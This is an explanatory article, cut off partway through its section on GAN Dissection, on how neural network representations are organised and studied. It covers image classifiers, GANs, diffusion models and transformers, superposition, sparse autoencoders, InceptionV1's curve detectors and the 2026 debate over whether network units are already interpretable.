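# How representations are organised in classifiers, generators and transformers

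## Classifiers, generators and transformers, and what a general account would claim

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Some networks label photographs, some produce photographs, and some predict text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines how such networks produce their outputs. Researchers study which properties of the input a network's internal numbers represent, at what stage these appear, and how one stage gives rise to the next. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. Researchers later turned to language models and kept the same vocabulary. This assumes that networks with different tasks and structures have something in common internally.

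A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the results. One common rule, ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. Without a nonlinear rule, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums. A layer's outputs are called activations. A unit is a single neuron or, in many image networks, a single channel (a kind of map, described below). All of a layer's activations for one input together form the network's representation of that input at that layer. A feature is a property that the network represents there, such as the presence of a curve.

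The training objective is a formula that scores the network's output. For a classifier, which maps an input to a label, the score usually depends on how much probability the network gave to the correct label. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the score, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The objective does not specify what the network should represent internally, such as edges, ears or grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers therefore have to study a trained network empirically to find out what is inside it.

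### How the main kinds of network turn input into output

A convolutional classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Each convolutional layer has many small sets of weights, often three or five positions wide, and applies each set at every position of the grid. The results from one set form a map of where some local pattern occurs, called a channel. The next layer takes these channels as its input. Activity in an earlier channel excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues explain in *Zoom In* (2020). The last layer produces one number per label, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities.

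A generative adversarial network, or GAN, runs from random numbers to an image. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x, real or generated, and puts out the probability that it is real. Training looks for the G that minimises, and the D that maximises, the quantity

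E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Updates to the two networks alternate. Given unlimited capacity, the process ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and D puts out one half for everything. Early in training there is a practical snag: D rejects the crude samples so confidently that G gets almost no useful signal, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested having G maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The generator never receives a training image as input. Whatever it has learned about images came to it through the discriminator, which is itself a classifier with two labels.

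Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this approach could produce high-quality images. Training mixes a real image x with random noise ε to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains. The network receives the mixture and the noise level, and is trained to predict ε with the smallest squared error. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) used 250 steps per image in its main tests. A diffusion model therefore has two kinds of depth, the layers within one pass and the sequence of passes.

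Text networks today are mostly transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Two kinds of component then alternate. Attention compares tokens with one another and moves information between positions, while a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Neither overwrites the vectors. Each adds its output to them, so that after layer ℓ the vectors equal

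h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that attention and the MLPs have added in layers 1 to ℓ),

where h_0 is the initial set of vectors. This running sum is the residual stream, and every later component reads from it.

BERT and GPT, two families of text transformer, differ in their training task and in which tokens can exchange information. A BERT-style network is trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage, and each token can attend to all the others. A GPT-style network is trained to predict the next token. A mask in its attention stops each token from attending to later ones, because otherwise the network could copy the token it is meant to predict. To generate text, a program samples one token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

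### Categories that cross

"Classifier" and "generator" describe what a network's output is for, while "transformer" describes how the network is wired. The two descriptions vary independently.

| Network | Takes in | Puts out | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional classifier | image | probability of each label | convolutions |
| Vision transformer | image, cut into patches | probability of each label | transformer, attention in all directions |
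| GAN generator | random numbers | image | usually convolutions |
| U-Net diffusion model | noisy image and noise level | the noise | convolutions with some attention |
| Diffusion transformer | noisy image (usually compressed) and noise level | the noise | transformer, attention in all directions |
| BERT-style encoder | text with gaps | probability of each token for each gap | transformer, attention in all directions |
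| GPT-style decoder | text so far | probability of each possible next token | transformer, attention to earlier tokens only |

The vision transformer is a classifier. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches, treated each patch as a token, and added an extra token whose final vector feeds the layer that produces the label. Convolutions build in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs, but a vision transformer has to learn most of this from data. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on about 300 million images, the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the best convolutional result in the comparison.

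The diffusion transformer is a generator. Earlier diffusion models used a U-Net, a mostly convolutional design. Peebles and Xie replaced it with a transformer modelled closely on the vision transformer and got better images than all earlier diffusion models on their ImageNet tests. By 2025 the design had displaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025). Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the dimensions of their "Base" vision transformer from BERT, and Peebles and Xie took theirs from the vision transformer. As a result, a transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token fills gaps in text in BERT, labels photographs in the vision transformer and removes noise in the diffusion transformer. If these three networks differ internally, their shared architecture and size are an unlikely cause, so the data and the objective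 are the first things to check.

GPT is both a classifier and a generator. At each step it classifies the text so far, with every token in its vocabulary as a possible label, and it generates text by sampling from the resulting probabilities. Generators can also be used as classifiers after training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cite image GPT, a transformer trained without labels to generate images pixel by pixel. A linear classifier trained on its internal activations labelled ImageNet photographs with up to 72% accuracy.

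The words "encoder" and "decoder" cause the most confusion in this area because each has two meanings. In one usage they give the direction of a mapping, where an encoder turns data into a representation and a decoder turns a representation back into data. Peebles and Xie, for example, ran their transformer on images that a separate convolutional encoder had compressed from 256 × 256 × 3 numbers to 32 × 32 × 4, a 48-fold reduction, and a matching decoder restored the pixels at the end. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that nearly all large image and video generators now work in a compressed space of this kind.

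In the other usage, applied to text transformers, "encoder" and "decoder" refer to the attention mask. An encoder lets every token attend to every other, and a decoder lets a token attend only to itself and earlier ones. The two usages coincided in the original transformer of 2017, a translation system with one part that read the source sentence and another that wrote the translation. BERT descends from the reading part and GPT from the writing part. The usages no longer coincide. A diffusion transformer generates images but is an encoder by its mask, and Peebles and Xie call the single linear layer at its end the "transformer decoder".

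### Candidate general accounts

The best-known attempt at a general account is *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues wrote at OpenAI after long study of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. It makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which are small subgraphs of the network that carry out an identifiable computation.
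3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is universality.

The essay presents all three claims as deliberately speculative. It compares them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Universality had the least support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image classifiers, such as AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks. All of these networks were convolutional, and nearly all were trained on ImageNet, so the evidence gives some support for universality across models but very little for universality across tasks. Olah and colleagues thought circuits would still be worth studying if universality were false, but researchers would have to study a few important networks one at a time,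 with no catalogue of features to carry over.

The part of the first claim about directions has since acquired a literature of its own, under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose each feature i has a direction φ_i in the space of a layer's activations. The hypothesis then takes the activations h for a given input to be roughly a sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where α_i is the strength of feature i in that input. Projecting h onto φ_i should measure the strength of the feature, and adding more of φ_i to h should push the network's behaviour accordingly.

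Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week lie around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute, and finding one linear feature is little evidence that the next will be linear. In two other language models, researchers found a linear representation of frequently mentioned relations, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. The best-known theoretical results apply only to a model's last layer. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a given model,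 layer, feature definition and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. This complicates comparisons between kinds of network, because "features are directions" could be true of a classifier and of a generator in largely unrelated senses.

A network's architecture also affects which directions are worth examining. Where a layer applies ReLU to each unit separately, the individual units have a special status, and a feature may well line up with one of them. Nothing in the design of a transformer's residual stream singles out particular coordinates, so features there could point in any direction. Studying a network unit by unit is therefore more natural for convolutional networks than for transformers. However, Anthropic researchers reported in a 2023 entry in the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*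 that some residual stream coordinates do stand out in practice, which they tentatively attributed to the training algorithm.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer with d units stores many more than d features by giving them overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. The price is interference. If each direction has length one, projecting h onto φ₁ gives

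α₁ + α₂(φ₁·φ₂) + α₃(φ₁·φ₃) + …,

and every term after the first is an error. The errors stay small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are active at a time. Superposition would explain why many units are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, though Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic units do not prove it.

The last family of accounts concerns whether separately trained networks converge. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which the networks learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their representations approach one shared form. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the best-known statement of the strong view. Barez and colleagues consider the weak form better supported.

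These accounts are logically separate. Every network could store its features as directions, in superposition, without any two networks sharing a feature, and two networks could share all their features but connect them differently.

### The tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict some property of the input. High accuracy shows that the property is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Accuracy can also depend on how the experimenter defines the property. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

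A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which usually has several times more entries than the layer has units. It is trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many directions at once. If superposition is right, dictionary entries should correspond to single features more often than units do.

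Ablation means removing a unit, a direction or a whole component and measuring how the output changes. Removing a direction w means subtracting the projection of h onto w from h. A large change in the output is evidence that the network relied on what was removed. If the output does not change, that is weaker evidence that the network did not rely on it, since another part of the network may carry the same information.

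The logit lens applies a transformer's final output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This produces a ranking of tokens, roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

### Four questions

Comparing a classifier, a generator and a language model comes down to four questions.

1. Do the networks represent the same features?
2. Do these features appear in the same order of depth?
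3. Do the same circuits connect them?
4. Does a tool that reads one network also read another?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, two networks could have the same kinds of features but in a different order. A classifier takes in pixels and outputs a label, so one would expect edge features in early layers and object features in late ones. A GAN generator outputs pixels, so if it has features for edges and objects, their order could well be reversed. In a diffusion model, the input and output are both image-like, and content can take shape across passes as well as across layers. A GPT-style network reads text and predicts a token of the same kind, so neither end is obviously the abstract one.

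Shared features do not guarantee shared circuits either. In InceptionV1, a curve detector combines evidence from simpler detectors for lines and shorter curves. A GAN generator has no input picture, so a unit that stood for curves would have to make later layers produce a curve, and the weights around it would serve a different function. Even among networks trained for the same job, identical outputs can come from different algorithms. It is also hard to tell whether two networks share a feature. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated across photographs, even though they are importantly different features. They would accept that circuits are universal only if they found matching features across several layers of several networks, with the same pattern of weights between them.

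A tool may work on two networks that have different features, or fail to transfer between two that share them. An SAE needs only activation vectors, so researchers can train one on almost any network, and its success is little evidence that two networks share features. The logit lens needs intermediate states that the output layer can accept. A transformer provides them because its residual stream keeps the same width throughout. In a convolutional classifier, the number of channels usually changes from layer to layer, so the final layer often cannot take earlier activations as input, whatever features they contain. Barez and colleagues note that most current tools were developed around transformers that predict text, and that many experiments measure behaviour by the next token, which has no direct equivalent in an image diffusion model. Some methods have nonetheless worked, with varying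 success, on Mamba and RWKV, two language models that replace standard attention with a recurrent state.

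## An image classifier examined neuron by neuron: InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. In 2020 and 2021 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, most of them at OpenAI, examined it unit by unit. They published their findings in the online journal *Distill*, in a series called Circuits that opened with the essay *Zoom In*.

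The researchers used two main methods to find out what a unit responds to. They collected the ImageNet photographs that activated it most, and they ran feature visualisation, in which a program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is evidence of what causes the unit to fire. But it shows only an extreme case, and the search can add incidental details that raise the activation slightly.

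The network has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine compound blocks, labelled 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. The first layer contains Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge or line at one angle. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the units of the first five layers into families, from edge detectors through textures to more complex patterns. Block 3a, the fourth layer, contains high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch of the image and smoothness on the other. The researchers had not expected these, and think they help to find the boundary of an object against a blurred background. Curve detectors are in 3b, the fifth layer. Detectors for parts such as floppy ears and wheels come later, and 4c, the eighth layer, has a unit for cars.

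The network's architecture imposes some of this order. A first-layer unit receives input from a patch seven pixels wide, and each later layer combines neighbouring outputs from the layer before it, so no early unit could detect a whole car.

### Reading a curve detector from its weights

The curve detectors are the best-understood part of the network. The ten in 3b each respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its response weakened and the detector for the next orientation responded more strongly. According to *Curve Detectors*, another article in the series, these neurons fire at only about 10% of image positions, and brightness, texture and colour have little effect on their responses.

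Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. Write a_i(q) for the activation of earlier unit i at position q. The activation of a curve detector at position p is then roughly

ReLU( b + Σ_i Σ_δ w_i(δ) · a_i(p + δ) ),

where δ runs over the 25 offsets of a 5 × 5 window, w_i(δ) is the weight for unit i at that offset, and b is a constant. The 25 weights for one earlier unit form a small picture, and Olah and colleagues found that these pictures make sense:

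- For the earlier curve detector with the same orientation, the positive weights trace an arc, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. The later unit therefore receives support wherever a short piece of curve lies along that arc.
- For the earlier detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.
- If the two orientations differ by a small angle, the positive weights are strongest on the side of the arc that fits the earlier detector better.

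To see how this separates a curve from a line, suppose, with invented numbers, that five positions lie on the arc, each with weight 1, and that b is −3. A full arc excites the matching early detector at all five positions, which gives 5 − 3 = 2. A straight line that touches the arc at one point excites it once, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, and ReLU turns this into zero. A curve that bends the other way gives an even lower sum before ReLU because it brings in the negative weights. Rotating the whole arrangement gives the circuit for the next curve detector.

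This description leaves out one intermediate ReLU and many small weights whose role nobody has worked out. Olah and colleagues therefore tested it by setting the weights of a replacement by hand, following the algorithm they had described. If the description had missed something important, the replacement should have behaved differently, but it behaved much like the original detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reconstruction.

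Later circuits combine more complex parts in the same way. In one circuit spanning four layers, separate units detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a final set of units responds to both orientations. The car unit in layer 4c responds to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part.

### The cat and car unit, and the car among the dogs

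Unit 55 of block 4e responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether it was detecting something common to all three and decided it was not, because its visualisation contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic and regarded them as a serious obstacle to reading circuits, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

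Layer 4c had a clean car unit, but the next layer had no dedicated car unit and spread the car signal across a number of units that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Since 4c already represented cars cleanly, this mixing did not look like a failure to separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called it superposition and proposed that it freed the network from reserving a unit for cars. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer could distinguish them from the overall pattern of activity.

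Superposition, as defined in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, requires more features than dimensions, so a network can have polysemantic units without it. For example, two units that each respond to a mixture of the same two features are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because two dimensions are enough for two features.

### More features than dimensions: a worked example

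Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise in practice. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The smallest interesting case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single number h to hold them both. One solution is

h = x₁ − x₂, with readings ReLU(h) for x₁ and ReLU(−h) for x₂.

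If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.8 and both readings are correct. They are also correct if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, which gives h = −0.5. But if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3, the readings are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong.

Whether sharing h between the two features reduces the error depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the other, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average squared error of the shared code is p²/3. A network that uses h for x₁ alone, and always guesses the average for x₂, has an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the shared code's error is about nine times smaller (0.003 against 0.031). If both features are always present, it is four times larger. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7.

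Five features fit into two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the others by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant before applying ReLU also removes the two readings of 0.31. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their readings fall to 0.19 each, while feature 2, which is inactive, has a reading of 0.62.

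The networks learned such arrangements on their own, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. As conditions changed, they switched abruptly between giving a feature its own dimension and storing it in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

Many researchers nonetheless took superposition to be the normal state of large networks. If units are arbitrary mixtures of features, the features have to be separated before anyone can study them, so these researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied SAEs to InceptionV1's early layers. It reports that they found additional curve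 detectors, at orientations where the known ones left gaps, and split some polysemantic units into simpler parts.

### The re-examination of 2026

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew its two best-known examples. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. The essay is subtitled "a working hypothesis".

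Almost no units in the network's last layer had been interpretable. For the essay's main experiment, Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements of the kind engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. Cammarata judged 99–100% of the new version's last-layer units easily interpretable, and anyone can browse them online. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller versions had coarser units, such as a single unit for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units for particular kinds. If a shortage of units causes superposition, the small versions should have been the most tangled.

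Better tools account for some of the improvement. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes a form of feature visualisation that keeps the synthetic image's effect on the unit close to that of real photographs. But the original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, so the architecture must matter too.

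On the new reading, the cat and car unit detects a V shape. Fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The old visualisations showed whiskers because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that the search for the image that most excites the unit drifted towards them. The new reading contradicts *Zoom In*, which had considered and ruled out a shared property. The suppression is good evidence for the new reading, since there is no particular reason to expect a detector for cats and cars to respond less to a ball. A full case would also have to explain why the unit responds to cat legs. The most direct test would be to show it plain drawn V shapes at different angles and widths, like the synthetic curves that the Circuits researchers used on the curve detectors.

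高 reports that Cammarata's team traced signals through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog units also respond more broadly to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. Later car units and later dog units both use this information.

The essay's strongest argument against the original interpretation is that Cammarata finds no later unit that recovers "car" from the dog units. If the network had stored "car" as a pattern across those units, some later unit should have weights that match the pattern. This is not quite conclusive, because a mechanism spread over many units would be harder to find. But *Zoom In* showed only this one circuit of the kind, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published example, so the evidence for superposition from real image circuits was already limited.

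In another test of the hypothesis, Cammarata cut block 3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, according to 高. All ten units were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the ten curve detectors, and two responded to various round shapes. In the toy calculation above, features present a tenth of the time, as curves are, do much better by sharing, so the result counts against applying the toy model directly to InceptionV1. However, the toy network must reproduce every feature, whereas a classifier can drop distinctions it does not need for the label.

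Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as a replacement for superposition. On this account, a unit first learns to detect one feature during training, then adds others, each related to a feature it already detects, whether the original or one added later. In a language model, one unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the unit polysemantic. Under recursive generalization, each feature in a unit is a small step from another, whereas under superposition the grouping is close to arbitrary, and knowing one feature barely helps predict the others.

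A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so an explanation made up after training is weak evidence. Watching the unit develop during training is better, because the hypothesis must then also predict the order in which its responses appear. For example, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself". Cammarata has followed units in this way, including the least legible ones in the original InceptionV1 design, and reports that they spread to neighbouring concepts.

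The essay is critical of SAEs. 高 says that in Cammarata's tests, SAE features responded to a range of things several times wider than the units they came from did, which suggests that SAEs may create some of the features they find. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports the opposite result, with SAEs finding narrower features in the same network. The two results may be compatible, because curve orientation is continuous and a larger dictionary can divide a continuous range into more pieces even if no unrelated features shared a unit. The polysemantic units that the SAEs split are harder to explain this way, unless they too have a common property that hasn't been found yet.

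There is also evidence that modern design alone does not eliminate polysemantic units. *PURE* (2024) found and separated such units in ResNets trained on ImageNet. ResNets already have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and make deep networks easier to train. Either residual connections are not the improvement that matters, or the older tools misled researchers here as well. An earlier paper, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, describes a change to the nonlinear rule in language models that substantially increased the share of interpretable units with little or no loss in performance. The researchers worried, however, that the change made some features clearer by hiding others. The same could be true of a last layer in which nearly every unit looks clean.

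### The claim extended to language models

The essay's broader claim is that language models are also far more legible than most researchers think. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata treated each unit's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of units interpretable, using weaker tools on an older model.

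Cammarata warns that the share depends on how weak an activation one counts. A unit for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The share also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two. The tools make mistakes too. One used only the preceding text and assigned the *Titanic* unit an unrelated job, when the unit was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata did not think a single score was important and had removed it, but early readers wanted one.

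A more systematic companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each unit, and another model could use these descriptions to tell passages that excite a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Most units had a single or dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

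In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP units describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a unit adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist. These inputs have little to do with each other, but the unit promoted the token "John" in both cases.

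Critics mainly object to the inference that a model is legible because its units are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their units on each token, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Describing each unit clearly does not explain what 286,000 of them do together. The 92.2% figure also leaves out a part of the network that every token passes through. With that part included, the Qwen model keeps about 18% of its active units under the same rule. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim.

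First reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside the best models that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's concerns whole computations and Cammarata's concerns single units.

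Researchers at Anthropic were still building on superposition shortly before the essay. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) assumes that units are polysemantic and studies a further consequence, which is that some features will be connected by accident. This would happen even with a perfect list of features, because all communication between layers must pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. In an earlier study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team had found that many strong connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two connected features never occurred together.

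In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP units. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would produce too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more. Linsefors also doubts that correcting the errors would be worth the network's resources, and cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are units. This view would reconcile some of the evidence, because Cammarata could be right about units while Anthropic's researchers are right about the residual stream.

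### Effects of one architecture

The dispute mostly does not concern the early layers. The curve detectors and the circuit that builds them do not depend on superposition. Since curve detectors also appear in other convolutional classifiers, they remain among the best candidates for features that all image classifiers share.

For several years researchers treated the arbitrary mixing seen in the late layers as a general property of neural networks and designed their main tools around it. If Cammarata's retraining result holds up, much of that mixing came from how one 2014 network was built and from a visualisation method biased towards cats and dogs. Other supposed laws of representation could have the same weakness if they rest on one architecture and one set of tools. The safest way to check is to change one of these at a time, as Cammarata did when retraining InceptionV1 on the same data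 at the same size.

The 300-fold size range also makes it harder to tell whether two networks share features. Suppose a small network has one unit for cars and a large one has separate units for particular kinds of car. No unit in the large network exactly matches the small network's car unit, but the large network's units may divide up what that unit covers. A comparison that looks for one-to-one matches would count this as a failure of universality.

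InceptionV1 can provide evidence about only half of the question of superposition, because it has no residual stream. Even a complete account of its units would not show how a transformer stores features in the stream that all its layers share.

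## An image generator examined unit by unit: Progressive GAN

Progressive GAN is a convolutional image generator that turns 512 random numbers into an image of 256 × 256 pixels. It is trained first on small, coarse images and then on increasingly large ones, hence the name. Like InceptionV1, it has channels that researchers can examine one at a time.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied versions of this network trained to imitate photographs of churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes. They asked whether the generator has internal variables for objects such as doors and trees, or only produces pixel patterns that people recognise as such objects.

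To make this precise, they cut the generator in two at some layer. The first part turns the random numbers z into that layer's representation r, and the second part turns r into the image x:

r = h(z), x = f(r).

The second part has no other input, so r must already determine whether the image will contain a tree. It might do so mainly through a small group of units, or through nearly every unit in the layer.

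### Matching units to objects

Dissection, the first half of the method, measures whether a unit is active where a given object appears. The researchers generate an image and record the unit's map, which in layer 4 is a grid of only 8 × 8 positions. They enlarge the map to the size of the image and keep the area where the activation exceeds a threshold. A separate segmentation network, trained on labelled photographs, marks the pixels of the same image that belong to the object. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

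IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas),

with the top and bottom each averaged over many images. For each pairing of a unit with an object, the researchers choose the threshold that makes the unit's area most informative about the object's.

An IoU of 1 means the two areas coincide. For areas of equal size, the fraction of each that overlaps is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). In a generator of dining rooms, unit 65 of layer 3 had an IoU of 0.34 with tables, which would mean that about half of each area overlapped if the two were equal in size. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit did not correspond to a single pattern of pixels. Of the layer's 512 units, 31 matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas, including one with an IoU of 0.29.

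When Bau and colleagues compared generators of different scenes, they used low thresholds for counting a match, requiring an IoU above 0.05 and agreement on more than 75% of pixels. Two unrelated areas that each cover a tenth of the image have an IoU of about 0.05 by chance (0.01/0.19) and agree on 82% of pixels. Some of the units counted for a large object such as a sofa could therefore be weak matches.

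A comparison with human raters gives more support to dissection's labels. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, described what the top images for each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator had in common. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them. It missed some of the others because the segmentation network had no category for what they responded to, such as the white bars above and below some pictures. Workers did not agree on a word for the remaining 311 units, although layer 4 was one of the layers richest in objects.

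### Switching units off and on

A unit may match trees without having any part in drawing them. To test for causes, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units to zero (ablation) or to the average values they have where the object is present (insertion), and left the other units alone. The average causal effect of the set on an object c is

ACE = E[s_c(image with the units forced on)] − E[s_c(image with the units forced off)],

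where s_c is 1 at a pixel that belongs to the object and 0 elsewhere, and E averages over images and positions. The researchers divide the result by the object's usual share of the image, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trees fill 30% of the tested positions with the units on, 4% with them off and 10% normally. The effect is then (0.30 − 0.04)/0.10 = 2.6.

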